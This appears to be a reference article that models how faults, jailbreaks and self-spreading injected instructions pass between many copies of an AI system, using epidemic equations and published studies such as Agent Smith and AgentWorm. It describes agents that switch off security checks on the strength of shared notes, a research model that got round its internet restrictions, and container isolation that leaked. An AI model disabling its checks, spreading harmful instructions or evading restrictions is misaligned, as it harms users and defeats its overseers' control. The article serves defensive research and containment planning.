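# Modelling how faults spread across many copies of a deployed AI system, and how fast patches must arrive

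## What can spread between copies of an AI system

Companies that sell AI products usually train one model and run thousands or millions of copies of it, as chat sessions, as assistants with access to someone's mail, or as the software in a fleet of robots. A flaw in one copy is usually present in all of them, and some failures also pass from copy to copy through messages, shared files and stored memory. Researchers have begun to model how faults spread using the mathematics of infectious disease. They sort the copies into a few states, such as affected and unaffected, set the rates at which copies move between them, and calculate how many copies a fault reaches before someone detects and repairs it.

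According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that together reach billions of users. A fault in one of those models can appear in every application that depends on it.

### What a copy is

A copy is one running deployment of a shared AI system. It runs on the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns input into output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what a product adds to the weights. The context is the text the model processes at a given moment, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the product has fetched. Some products add an external memory, a store of notes or records that outlasts the conversation.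 Many add tools, which let the system run code or send a message, and feed the results back into the context. Permissions determine which accounts and files those tools can reach. An agent is a copy that uses tools in a loop, with each result shaping the next action.

All copies of one version have the same weights, which stay fixed in use because, as Lin points out, the model does not go on learning once training ends. Everything else can differ. For example, a copy that answers refund requests and a copy that tidies a hospital's appointment list may have no text in common.

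Copies of an AI system share the same weights, so one flaw can be present in every copy, much as every installation of a program has the program's bugs. The flaw does harm only if something in a copy's context brings it out and the copy's tools and permissions let the mistake reach something that matters. Copies often load the same standing instructions and tool library too, and a flaw there is just as widespread. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that even separately developed models may have vulnerabilities in common, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

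Modellers have to choose what counts as one copy, and the choice affects any calculation. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, count each active session of an agent, so the same model can be healthy in one session and misbehaving in another at the same time. For a personal assistant that keeps its memory for months, the natural unit is the account, and for a robot it is the machine. A chat that ends after ten minutes has little time to pass anything on, whereas an assistant with a long memory can hold a harmful note until somebody looks for it.

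### Shared flaws, bad updates and contagion

A fault is a flaw or harmful state, whether accidental or planted, that makes a copy misbehave. Many copies can have the same fault because of a shared flaw, a bad update or contagion.

A shared flaw is present in every copy from the day of release and affects each one independently. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant misreads invoices that put the day before the month. Each copy pays a bill in the wrong month when it receives such an invoice. The failures may be spread over a year, or thousands may happen in one morning because a large supplier has changed its invoice template.

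In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, express the difference from ordinary failures in a formula. It treats the harm from each agent as the sum of a common shock, which hits every agent on the same model, and a private part that varies independently from agent to agent. The private parts average out as the fleet grows, but the common shock does not shrink, so a large fleet is no safer against it than a small one.

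A bad update spreads from the centre to every copy. In another invented case, a retailer edits the standing instructions that every copy of its service assistant loads, and accidentally drops the line that requires confirmation before a cancellation. Within minutes, the whole fleet is cancelling orders on ambiguous requests. Nagaraj and Lee class a bad model update as a common shock too, but it has a date and an earlier version without the fault exists, which helps the people who must deal with it. Updates can also arrive from outside the company. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, count model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels among the parts of an AI supply chain, and warn that a compromise there can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risk. The channel that delivers bad updates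 is usually the one that delivers fixes, so a company that can repair every copy in ten minutes can also break every copy that quickly.

A fault can spread between copies of an AI system only if the copies can influence one another. For example, suppose several hundred assistants in an office, one per employee, share a folder of working notes. One assistant fails to upload a file, wrongly blames a security check, and writes in the folder that uploads work once the check is off. A second assistant retrieves the note during a similar task, switches off its own check, and repeats the advice in its project notes, where other assistants find it.

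Only the context and stored state change during this process, so an engineer who compared an affected assistant's weights with the original file would find them identical. Wu and colleagues describe agent sessions that move between healthy and harmful states in this way, and *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) traces the lasting influence to conversation transcripts and compressed memory.

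Faults can spread between agents through messages, common memory stores and data that passes through tools, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). In the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants picked up a harmful goal from files that other assistants had shared. Faults can also spread without an attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases in which one agent's mistaken output enters the next agent's work as valid input, often with broader consequences at each step. Agents on the same model are worse at catching such errors because they tend to have the same blind spots. The memory survey also describes agents that store harmful goals in a form that a later agent can pursue, even if it runs on a different model.

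Copies may also be connected in ways that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined how public test set-ups keep parallel agent runs apart. They found that two instances of one coding agent, in separate containers (isolated software environments on the same machine), shared a default network. The researchers made a file available from one container and could read it in the other, until they switched off the receiving container's network. The test showed that the path was open, but not whether an agent would find it unaided, because the researchers supplied the address themselves.

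Bad updates, shared flaws and contagion can look the same to an operator at first, because all the operator sees is many copies misbehaving. When OpenAI agents with separate tasks turned up on the same unauthorised message board, Wu and colleagues could not tell from the public reports whether the agents had learned its location through an unnoticed channel between them, from common inputs, or by independent discovery. The timing of new cases gives some indication of the cause. After a bad update, cases follow the release schedule. With a shared flaw, they follow whatever triggers it, and under contagion they appear among copies that had contact with earlier cases. The distinction matters because cutting the connections between copies would contain contagion but would not fix a bad update or a shared flaw.

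### Susceptible, affected, cleaned and patched

The names for the states come from epidemiology. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), Kermack and McKendrick modelled how infected people spread a disease by contact until they recover or die. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993). The analogy is looser for software because an operator can reset copies, halt them all at once or update them together, which no health authority can do to people.

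A susceptible copy is not affected now but would be if the fault reached it. An affected copy has an active fault or can pass the fault on, so an assistant that works normally still counts as affected if it keeps a harmful note in a file that others use. Wu and colleagues add an intermediate "exposed" state for a session that has received harmful material but has not yet acted on it or passed it on.

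Cleaning removes the harmful state from a copy, while patching stops the fault from affecting it. Kermack and McKendrick assumed that a single infection confers complete immunity, so recovery and protection arrive together in their model, but in software they are separate events. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) returned a cleaned machine directly to the uninfected pool, where the virus could reach it again. Wu and colleagues likewise allow a reset agent session to become susceptible again. In the invented office, an assistant that an engineer resets on Tuesday can retrieve the same note on Wednesday and switch off its check a second time. The notes folder is a reservoir, meaning contaminated material that can affect copies after the copy that wrote it is clean.

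A patched assistant may ignore the bad advice, but unless its old project notes are cleaned up, they can still mislead unpatched assistants.

### Stopping, cleaning, filtering and replacing

Operators have four kinds of remedy, and each leaves something behind.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the copy | The model produces no more output | Harmful notes and files; actions already taken |
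| Clean the copy | Context and stored state return to a good version | Susceptibility to the same fault |
| Filter its inputs | Known harmful material no longer enters the context | Copies already affected; variants that the filter misses |
| Replace its model | The weights | Harmful context, memory and files |

In the epidemic models, stopping and cleaning make up the clean-up rate, because they act on affected copies. Filters and new weights count towards the patch rate to the extent that they protect susceptible copies.

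Stopping the affected copies is the quickest response. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for its internal research jobs. Whenever a job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job is still authorised, and it refuses requests within 35 seconds of a stop order. This does not rely on the job's own code. OpenAI's service for outside customers is more centralised and already had a way to take a model down. Stopping copies also ends the service they provide, and the operator has to stop healthy copies too if it cannot tell them from affected ones.

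Closing a chat session without memory is enough to clean it. Cleaning an agent with stored state is harder, because the agent may have summarised a harmful note, and the summary may survive after someone deletes the original. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore measures how completely a rollback covers all the discovered descendants that need repair, not just the first item reported. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rebuilding every changeable store from a separately protected good source. Even then, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) stresses, rolling back the agent does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as a payment it has sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises operators to identify irreversible actions before they enable a change, and to put stricter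 controls on those actions.

There is little research on this stage. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, covers 452 safeguards, of which 14 correct a compromised state and 2 deal with recovery.

Without changing the model's weights, a filter blocks the material that causes a fault. It blocks only the forms it detects, so a copy behind a filter is patched against some versions of the fault and still susceptible to others. *AIR* (2026), an incident-response system for agents, places a similar barrier later, at the planning stage. After an incident, it prompts the agent to derive a rule, then checks the agent's plans against that rule to block incidents of the same type.

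Replacing the model is the direct fix for a flaw in the weights. But further training, as Lin explains, alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so a repair can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A new model may not help at all against contagion. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns responders not to assume that replacing the model ends an incident. In the office, for example, the new model would work from the same folder of notes.

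### From the first affected copy to the last fix

Five moments divide an outbreak: the first affected copy, detection, the fix being ready, the fix starting to reach copies, and the last copy fixed. In the office example, with invented times, the first assistant saves its bad note at 9:00 on Monday. An engineer recognises the problem at 15:00 on Wednesday, so the detection delay is 54 hours. A filter and a clean notes folder are ready at 11:00 on Thursday, and the first assistants receive them at 17:00 that day. The patch delay, written τ (tau) in epidemic models, is the time from detection until the first copies receive the fix. Here it is 26 hours, including the six hours after the fix was ready. The last assistant gets the fix the following Tuesday. The patch rate is how fast copies receive the fix between Thursday and Tuesday.

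Operators can halt copies before a fix exists, but recognising a fault does not by itself stop it. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring system detected a research model that had found a way round its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

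The start and end of a fault's spread are the hardest points to date. The release log records when a bad update went out, but dating the start of contagion requires tracing the harmful note back through copies and summaries to the assistant that first wrote it, and logs may not go back that far. The end is hard to date because an assistant on a laptop that stays switched off all week misses the fix. If it still has the old advice in its memory when it comes back, it can write that advice into the clean folder, where any unpatched assistant can pick it up.

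## Compartment equations for affected, cleaned and patched copies

The size of an outbreak depends on how fast the fault spreads between copies and how fast operators remove it. Compartmental models group copies by state and describe this process with a few equations, without tracking individual copies.

The examples use an invented fleet of 100,000 copies of one assistant. One copy is affected on day 0, the transmission rate β is 0.6 per day and, in models where operators clean copies, the clean-up rate γ is 0.1 per day. The figures for this fleet and the recalculations of published models were calculated for this reference.

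### No cleaning: the SI model

The SI model has only susceptible and affected copies (the I stands for "infected", the epidemiologists' word). Let N be the number of copies and I the number affected. Each affected copy would affect β others per day if every copy it met were susceptible. The usual assumption is homogeneous mixing, under which every copy is equally likely to meet every other copy, so only a share (N − I)/N of its contacts can still catch the fault. The number of affected copies then rises each day by

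dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N

Wu and colleagues calculate the transmission rate, β, by multiplying the rate at which an affected session passes material to others by the probability that a recipient adopts it. Engineers could measure these two quantities separately. An assistant that shares six notes a day, each with a one-in-ten chance of changing another assistant's behaviour, has β = 0.6 per day.

At first nearly every contact is susceptible, so dI/dt is close to βI and the outbreak grows exponentially. It doubles every (ln 2)/β days, which is about 28 hours in the invented fleet. Growth slows as more contacts already have the fault, and the full solution is an S-shaped curve:

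I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt))

In the invented fleet, about 400 copies are affected on day 10, half of all copies shortly after day 19, and 99% by day 27. Every copy is eventually affected, however small β is, because nothing in the model removes the fault. The SI model therefore suits only the period before anyone notices the fault, and only copies that keep their state, unlike chat sessions without memory.

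### Cleaning without patching: the SIS model

Now suppose operators reset affected copies at the rate γ, and a reset copy can catch the fault again. This is the SIS model:

dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N − γI

With γ = 0.1 per day, a copy stays affected for 1/γ = 10 days on average. While nearly all copies are susceptible, the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The early growth rate is therefore

r = β − γ

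which is 0.5 per day in the invented fleet, and the doubling time is (ln 2)/0.5, or about 1.4 days. The reproduction number R0 is the number of copies that one affected copy affects at the start. It causes β new cases a day for 1/γ days, so

R0 = β/γ

which is 6. The growth rate is positive exactly when R0 is above 1. This is why van den Driessche (2017), in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models*, treats R0 as the threshold that determines whether a disease dies out.

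Outbreaks in two fleets with the same R0 can grow at different speeds. A second invented fleet with β = 6 and γ = 1 per day also has R0 = 6, but its growth rate is 5 per day and its outbreak doubles every 3.3 hours. If each outbreak starts with one affected copy, staff who need a day to respond would face about 150 affected copies in the faster fleet and one or two in the slower one.

An SIS outbreak settles where dI/dt = 0, which gives I = N(1 − 1/R0), or about 83,300 affected copies in the invented fleet. At that level, operators clean about 8,300 copies a day and the fault spreads to the same number of clean ones. Cleaning alone ends the outbreak only if γ exceeds β, which here means resetting an affected copy in under 40 hours on average instead of ten days.

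These equations track averages, but chance matters while only a few copies have the fault. In the invented fleet, a lone affected copy has a 1/7 probability of being reset before it transmits the fault and a 6/7 probability of transmitting it to a second copy first. Let x be the probability that an outbreak starting from one copy dies out by chance. After a transmission, the outbreaks from both copies must die out, which has probability x², so x = 1/7 + (6/7)x². The solution below 1 is x = 1/6, which is 1/R0, so one outbreak in six would disappear before anyone saw it.

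Below the threshold, every outbreak dies out, though it may reach several copies first. Wu and colleagues' formula for the expected size of a cascade, counting the first copy, reduces to 1/(1 − R0) when all sessions are alike. This gives five copies at R0 = 0.8 and twenty at R0 = 0.95.

### Cleaning and patching together: the SIR model

In the SIR model a cleaned copy also receives the fix. Let S be the number of susceptible copies and R the number cleaned and patched:

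dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The early equation is the same as before, so R0 and r are unchanged. For the first two weeks, the daily counts of affected copies would hardly differ between the two models, so an operator could not tell from those counts whether the cleaned copies were protected.

The difference appears once susceptible copies run short. The number of affected copies peaks when the number of susceptible copies, S, falls to N/R0, because each affected copy then affects on average just one more before it is reset. In the invented fleet, this happens with about 16,700 copies still susceptible and 53,500 affected. The number affected then falls to zero.

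How many copies has it reached by then? Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R0·S/N, whose solution is S = N·e^(−R0·R/N) when almost every copy starts out susceptible. At the end no affected copies remain, so the share z that the fault ever reached satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a calculator can find z by repeated substitution. It is 18% for R0 = 1.1, 58% for 1.5 and 80% for 2. For the hypothetical fleet with R0 = 6 it is 99.75%, so about 250 copies are never affected. Patching copies only as they are cleaned ends an outbreak but, at a high R0, protects very few of them from the fault. Operators normally patch susceptible copies as well, and the number they protect depends largely on the delay before they start.

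Real clean-ups often fall between SIS and SIR. Suppose that in the invented fleet only one cleaned copy in ten also gets the fix. The number of affected copies still climbs to a high plateau, since most cleaned copies catch the fault again. It then falls at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per day, taking about 69 days to halve.

### A silent stage: the SEIR model

The SEIR model adds an exposed state, E, for copies that hold harmful material but do not yet act on it or pass it on. Copies leave this state at a rate σ (sigma):

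dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

R0 is still β/γ, because every exposed copy eventually becomes able to spread the fault and then spreads it for as long as before. *SEIR+D epidemic modeling of infectious disease dynamics in Ebolowa*, which models disease in a Cameroonian town, gives the same formula.

The growth rate does change. Early in an outbreak both E and I grow in proportion to e^(rt). Substituting that into the middle two equations gives rE = βI − σE and rI = σE − γI, and eliminating E and I leaves

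(r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ

If the silent stage lasts one day on average (σ = 1 per day), the growth rate r in the invented fleet falls from 0.5 to 0.35 per day, and the doubling time rises from 1.4 to 2.0 days. The fault still ends up affecting 99.75% of copies, but it takes longer to do so.

An analyst who estimated R0 from the two-day doubling time without knowing about the silent stage would use R0 = 1 + r/γ and get about 4.5 instead of 6.

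A copy that looks healthy but already spreads the fault counts as affected, so SEIR is the wrong model for it. The number of affected copies then grows as fast as in the SIR model, and visible harm lags behind. In the invented fleet, if harm appears exactly one day after a copy starts spreading the fault, the true number of affected copies is about 1.6 times the visible number throughout the growth phase.

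### Random chats between a million agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, derived an SIS model for AI agents from the rules of their interaction. Each simulated agent had a record of recent chats and an album of images. In every round, the simulation randomly paired the N agents, with one questioner and one answerer in each pair. The questioner chose an image from its album and asked about it, and the image went into the answerer's album, so a harmful image could pass only from questioner to answerer.

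Let c be the share of agents that carry the harmful image. In a randomly chosen pair, the questioner carries it and the answerer does not with probability c(1 − c). Let β be the probability that the image then takes hold in the answerer. There are N/2 pairs, so one round produces (N/2)βc(1 − c) new carriers on average. Let γ be the probability that a carrier loses the image in a round. Dividing by N gives the share of carriers in the next round:

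c(next) = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2

Strictly, the number of new carriers is random, but with many agents the fluctuations are negligible as a share of N. Gu and colleagues then treat the rounds as continuous time:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is the SIS equation with a transmission rate of β/2 per round. The rate is halved because a carrier asks the questions in only half of its chats. In the terms used for the invented fleet, r = β/2 − γ and R0 = β/(2γ).

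To solve the equation, replace c with its reciprocal, u = 1/c. The result is du/dt = β/2 − ru, which is linear and has a standard solution. Converting back, and writing c0 for the initial share and M for 1 − 2γ/β, gives

c(t) = M / (1 + (M/c0 − 1)e^(−rt))

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers rises or falls to M from any starting point. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, M is 75%. If 95% of carriers misbehave in each round, the share of misbehaving agents then settles at 71%. Simulations with 16,384 agents followed the predicted curves.

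If β is at most 2γ, the image dies out. The share of carriers falls exponentially when β is below 2γ, but much more slowly when the two are equal, following c = 2c0/(2 + c0βt). If half of all agents start as carriers, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, 8% would still carry the image after 100 rounds. Gu and colleagues propose β ≤ 2γ as a test for any defence, which must meet it by lowering the chance of transmission or speeding up recovery. They leave designing a practical defence that passes the test as an open problem.

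Agents in their simulations recovered because a full album dropped its oldest image whenever a new one arrived. Shorter albums therefore meant a higher recovery rate, γ. In one setting with 256 agents, 78% were misbehaving in round 16 when albums held ten images, and 54% when they held two.

The solution also gives the time to reach a chosen share c from a single carrier (c0 = 1/N), when N is large:

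T = (1/r)[ln N + ln(cM/(M − c))]

The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm, so a much larger population takes only a little longer to infect. With β = 1 and γ = 0, Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents takes about 14 rounds more than infecting a million. This estimate is slightly too low because it uses a continuous-time equation, in which the number of carriers can grow by a factor of up to e^0.5, or 1.65, per round. In the round-by-round equation the factor is at most 1.5, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 17 rounds.

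"Agent Smith: A Single Image Can Jailbreak One Million Multimodal LLM Agents Exponentially Fast" (2024) reports simulations of agents built with LLaVA-1.5, an open model of that time that processes images and text. In the largest simulation, which had one million agents, almost all of them were misbehaving after 27 to 31 rounds.

*Agent Smith* gives two accounts of how this run started. The caption of its opening figure describes one randomly chosen agent, while the text describes putting the image into 1,024 agents' albums to save computation. The reported spread is consistent with 1,024 starting carriers. If the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, one carrier becomes on average at most about 290,000 after 31 rounds, which is less than a third of the population. With perfect transmission, the round-by-round equation takes about 41 rounds to pass 99% from a single carrier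 but only 24 from 1,024, so 27 to 31 rounds is plausible for a slightly imperfect fault that starts with 1,024.

The β in this model is a chance per chat, so it cannot be compared directly with the invented fleet's 0.6 per day. Thirty-one rounds last half an hour if agents chat every minute and a month if they chat once a day. Chatting more often can raise R0 as well as speed up the spread. Suppose β is 1 and staff clean half of all carriers every day. With one chat a day, γ is 0.5 per round, so β equals 2γ and the fault is just contained. With ten chats a day, the same cleaning gives a γ of about 0.067 per round, and R0 rises to about 7.5.

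### Forty thousand agents, half of them cleaned every cycle

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, applied an SIS model to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active instances. In an isolated testbed, they measured how often a self-spreading fault took hold in a new agent. The rate ranged from 40% for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on MiniMax-M2.5. They then used these rates to project the spread among 40,000 agents that each meet five peers per interaction cycle.

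The projection uses continuous rates derived from the per-cycle chances. If p is the success rate, the number of affected agents would grow by a factor of 1 + 5p per cycle without cleaning, which corresponds to a transmission rate of b = ln(1 + 5p). If operators clean a share γ of affected agents per cycle, the clean-up rate is g = −ln(1 − γ). The steady share of affected agents is 1 − g/b.

When operators clean half of the affected agents each cycle, g = ln 2 = 0.69. For Kimi-K2.5, b = ln 3 = 1.10, so the steady share of affected agents is 1 − 0.69/1.10 = 37%. For MiniMax-M2.5, b = ln 5.2 = 1.65, and the share is 58%. These shares match the published range. When operators clean only 5% per cycle, the same formula gives the published 95 to 97%.

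A constant level like this can last only if cleaned agents keep catching the fault again. At the 37% level, operators would clean about 10,000 of the 40,000 agents in every cycle while the fault spread to another 10,000. If each cleaned agent also receives a patch instead, the SIR equations with the same b and g give the results in the last two columns of this table.

| Model running the agents | Success rate | Steady share affected, no patch | Peak share affected, with patch | Share ever affected, with patch |
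| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 37% | 8% | 63% |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 48% | 14% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 56% | 20% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 58% | 22% | 88% |

Patching ends the outbreak and keeps its peak well below the unpatched steady level. Still, the fault reaches 63 to 88% of agents at some point, or roughly 25,000 to 35,000. If each affected agent does its damage in its first cycle, the last column is the relevant measure.

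The patched figures are sensitive to the conversion into continuous rates. If each agent completes its five contacts before facing a 50% chance of cleaning in each cycle, it spreads the fault for two cycles on average and affects 10p others, which is 4 for Kimi-K2.5 and 8.4 for MiniMax-M2.5. The final-size equation then gives at least 98% for every model. The 63 to 88% range follows from the published rates, but the true figure could be higher under the same measurements.

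From the 37 to 58% result, Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent a platform-wide outbreak, and that operators need controls that stop the fault from persisting in an agent, which in compartment terms are patches. Under their formula, cleaning can still succeed if it is fast enough. b falls below g when operators clean more than 67% of affected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for MiniMax-M2.5. Whether operators can achieve this depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection does not give in hours or days.

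The paper also uses R0 for two different quantities. One is 5p, which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2, and the other is b/g, which ranges from 21 to 32 when operators clean 5% of agents per cycle.

Counting infections one generation at a time gives the smaller number. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, uses this method. Each affected agent contacts k others, and each contact succeeds with probability p, so the average number of new cases per affected agent is kp. Making a model ten times harder to affect leaves kp unchanged if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the population size minus one.

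But kp equals R0 only if an affected agent gets a single round of contacts. In the OpenClaw projection, an agent stays affected for about 20 cycles when cleaning is at 5%, so 5p is the number of new cases each affected agent causes per cycle. Treating kp as R0 can therefore reverse the prediction of whether a fault will spread. If each agent met one peer per cycle and the success rate were 40%, kp would be 0.4, which appears well under the threshold of 1, but b/g would be 6.6 and about 85% of agents would be affected in the steady state.

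All these figures assume that a success rate measured in a testbed holds in every real contact. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because ordinary messages would dilute the harmful ones, people might notice and intervene, and some operators change the default settings. Wu and colleagues' benchmark measures one handover at a time, so they think R0 should be estimated in a running deployment, using its actual contacts and recovery times.

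### Attacks that keep arriving from outside

Schastlivaia and Karjauv (2025) estimated R0 for eight kinds of AI deployment, from retail bots to medical agents. They wrote the paper for the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a weekend hackathon that Apart Research ran with two other organisations. It uses an SEIR model with three additions. Attacks arrive from outside the population, operators replace old agents with fresh ones (turnover), and removed agents can become susceptible again. Write a for the rate of outside attack on each susceptible agent, m for turnover, and w for the rate at which removed agents return to the susceptible state. (The paper uses other letters.) The equations are

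dS/dt = wR − βSI/N − aS + m(N − S)

dE/dt = βSI/N + aS − σE − mE

dI/dt = σE − γI − mI

dR/dt = γI − wR − mR

The paper uses R0 = β/(γ + m) and reports values from 0.002 for critical infrastructure to 2.353 for research assistants, with medical agents at 1.293. It singles out research as needing immediate attention, although its own table labels research "low" risk. Two of the eight values are below 0.1, the paper's lower limit for a realistic R0.

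The estimates depend heavily on β, which rests on a guess about how often agents are in contact. Schastlivaia and Karjauv took success rates from published attack tests and detection times from cybersecurity reports, but they describe the contact factors that convert success rates into transmission rates as "guestimation". R0 is proportional to the contact factor. The published R0 for customer service agents is 0.469, so a contact factor 2.2 times larger would raise it above the threshold of 1. A contact factor a third as large would bring research assistants below the threshold.

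The outside attack term causes a deeper problem because it leaves the model with no fault-free equilibrium. An R0 threshold describes what happens when one affected agent enters a population that has none and would otherwise stay that way. Setting S = N and E = I = R = 0 in the second equation gives dE/dt = aN, which is positive, so newly exposed agents appear even when nobody has the fault. Uggenti and McCluskey (2018), in *Global Stability for Infectious Disease Models That Include Immigration of Infected Individuals*, likewise conclude that a disease arriving steadily with infected migrants has no disease-free state and therefore no basic reproduction number. Brauer and van den Driessche, in *Models for transmission of disease with immigration of infectives*, proved that with such immigration, a disease that leaves no immunity settles at the same level of infection from any starting point.

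The hackathon paper nevertheless reports that its populations tend towards a disease-free state when R0 is below 1. Its equations allow that only if a is zero. With middling values from the paper's ranges (a = 0.001, σ = 0.5, γ = 0.1, w = 0.01 and m = 0.001 per day) and β set to zero so that agents cannot affect one another, about 0.9% of agents are affected at any time. That is 900 agents in a population of 100,000.

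In such a model, the ratio R0 = β/(γ + m) still measures how far contact between agents multiplies the outside attacks. If R0 is 0.469 for customer service agents, each successful outside attack leads to about 1.9 affected agents in total, from the formula 1/(1 − R0). An operator in that position would gain more from blocking the attacks at their source than from isolating agents from one another.

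Two smaller choices also distort the results. The formula for R0, β/(γ + m), ignores that turnover removes some exposed agents before they can spread anything, which overstates R0 by half at the extremes of the published ranges. The paper calls w the "patching rate", but in its equations w is the rate at which removed agents become susceptible again. Raising it therefore leaves more agents open to attack, the opposite of what a patch does.

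### Contaminated files that outlast their writers

None of the models so far includes the shared notes that misled the office assistants. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with germs that survive outside the body. *SEIR model for COVID-19 dynamics incorporating the environment and social distancing* adds a compartment for virus in the surroundings, which infected people add to and which decays over time.

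A reservoir of contaminated files can work the same way. Let W be the number of contaminated notes, v the number that an affected copy writes per day, κ (kappa) the number of copies that one note affects per day while nearly all are susceptible, and δ (delta) the rate at which notes are deleted or fall out of use. With cleaning but no patching, the equations are

dI/dt = (βI + κW)(N − I)/N − γI

dW/dt = vI − δW

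An affected copy now spreads the fault in two ways. It affects β/γ others directly. It also writes v/γ notes before its reset, and each note lasts 1/δ days and affects κ/δ copies. Adding the two routes gives

R0 = β/γ + (v/γ)(κ/δ)

Suppose an affected copy in the invented fleet writes one contaminated note every two days (v = 0.5), and each note lasts 20 days (δ = 0.05) and affects one copy every ten days (κ = 0.1). Each note then affects two copies in its lifetime. At the original clean-up rate, R0 rises from 6 to 16.

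If operators reset affected copies after one day on average (γ = 1), direct spread gives an R0 of only 0.6, and a model without the reservoir predicts that the outbreak will fade. The notes add 1.0, which raises R0 to 1.6, so the outbreak keeps growing. It doubles only about every 12 days, and staff could mistake it for a few leftover cases. To bring R0 below 1, they would have to reset copies in less than 15 hours on average, or keep the one-day resets and make sure that notes last less than eight days.

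Calculations of this kind often use the next-generation matrix, a table of how many cases of each type one case of each type produces, whose largest eigenvalue is R0. The value depends on which events are counted as new infections. The COVID-19 model counts the shedding of virus as a new infection, and treating each contaminated note that way in the invented fleet would give 1.34 instead of 1.6. Both values cross 1 under the same conditions, so either can be used to tell whether the outbreak grows, but they should not be compared with each other.

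Faster resets help in this model by giving a copy less time to write notes, so they do not help if it writes them immediately. If every affected copy in the invented fleet writes one note within minutes of picking up the fault, each note still affects two copies, and R0 stays above 2 however quickly operators reset the writers. Only removing the notes sooner or patching the copies that read them can lower R0. Operators may have little time to act. In the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, half of the infections from shared files came within three simulation steps of the file's creation.

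A reservoir can also restart an outbreak that seemed to be over. If operators reset every copy in the hypothetical fleet at the same time but leave 1,000 contaminated notes in place, about 100 copies pick up the fault again within a day.

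## Flaws that every copy carries from the start

The leftover notes introduce faults from outside the fleet, at a rate that does not depend on how many copies already have the fault. A shared flaw in the model's weights or standing instructions works the same way, because a copy goes wrong when it receives an input that triggers the flaw, such as an oddly dated invoice or a flooded road.

### A trigger from outside

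Let α (alpha) be the rate per day at which an unaffected copy meets an input that sets off the flaw. The contagion term in the SI model, βI(N − I)/N, gives way to a term that does not contain the number of affected copies as a multiplier:

dI/dt = α(N − I)

If no copy is affected at the start, the share triggered by time t is

I(t)/N = 1 − e^(−αt)

The table, calculated for this reference, compares this curve with the SI curve for the invented fleet of 100,000 copies (β = 0.6 per day). With α set at 0.036 per day, both curves reach about half the fleet on day 19.

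| Day | Affected by an outside trigger | Affected by contagion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,500 | 2 |
| 5 | 16,500 | 20 |
| 10 | 30,200 | 400 |
| 19 | 49,500 | 47,200 |
| 27 | 62,200 | 99,100 |
| 40 | 76,300 | 100,000 |

The trigger affects about 3,500 copies on the first day and slightly fewer on each later day, because fewer untriggered copies remain. Contagion peaks around day 19, when it infects 15,000 copies a day, and then quickly runs out of copies to infect.

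If operators reset affected copies at rate γ but leave the flaw in place, the affected share settles at α/(α + γ), which is 26% here with γ = 0.1 per day. No R0 threshold applies, as with the steady outside attacks in the hackathon model. Faster resets always lower this share, but it reaches zero only if operators fix the flaw or keep the trigger away from the copies.

### Telling a common trigger from contagion

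Early growth is the easiest evidence to get for telling contagion from a steady trigger. Under contagion, the total grows by a constant factor each day (1.8 in the example) and follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Under a steady trigger, the daily number of new cases barely changes, going from 3,500 to 3,400 to 3,300.

A sudden jump in failures suggests a single central event. Around 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan in March 2026, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). A fault spreading from car to car would have had to move extremely fast to produce that pattern, but the public account gives no cause more specific than a system failure.

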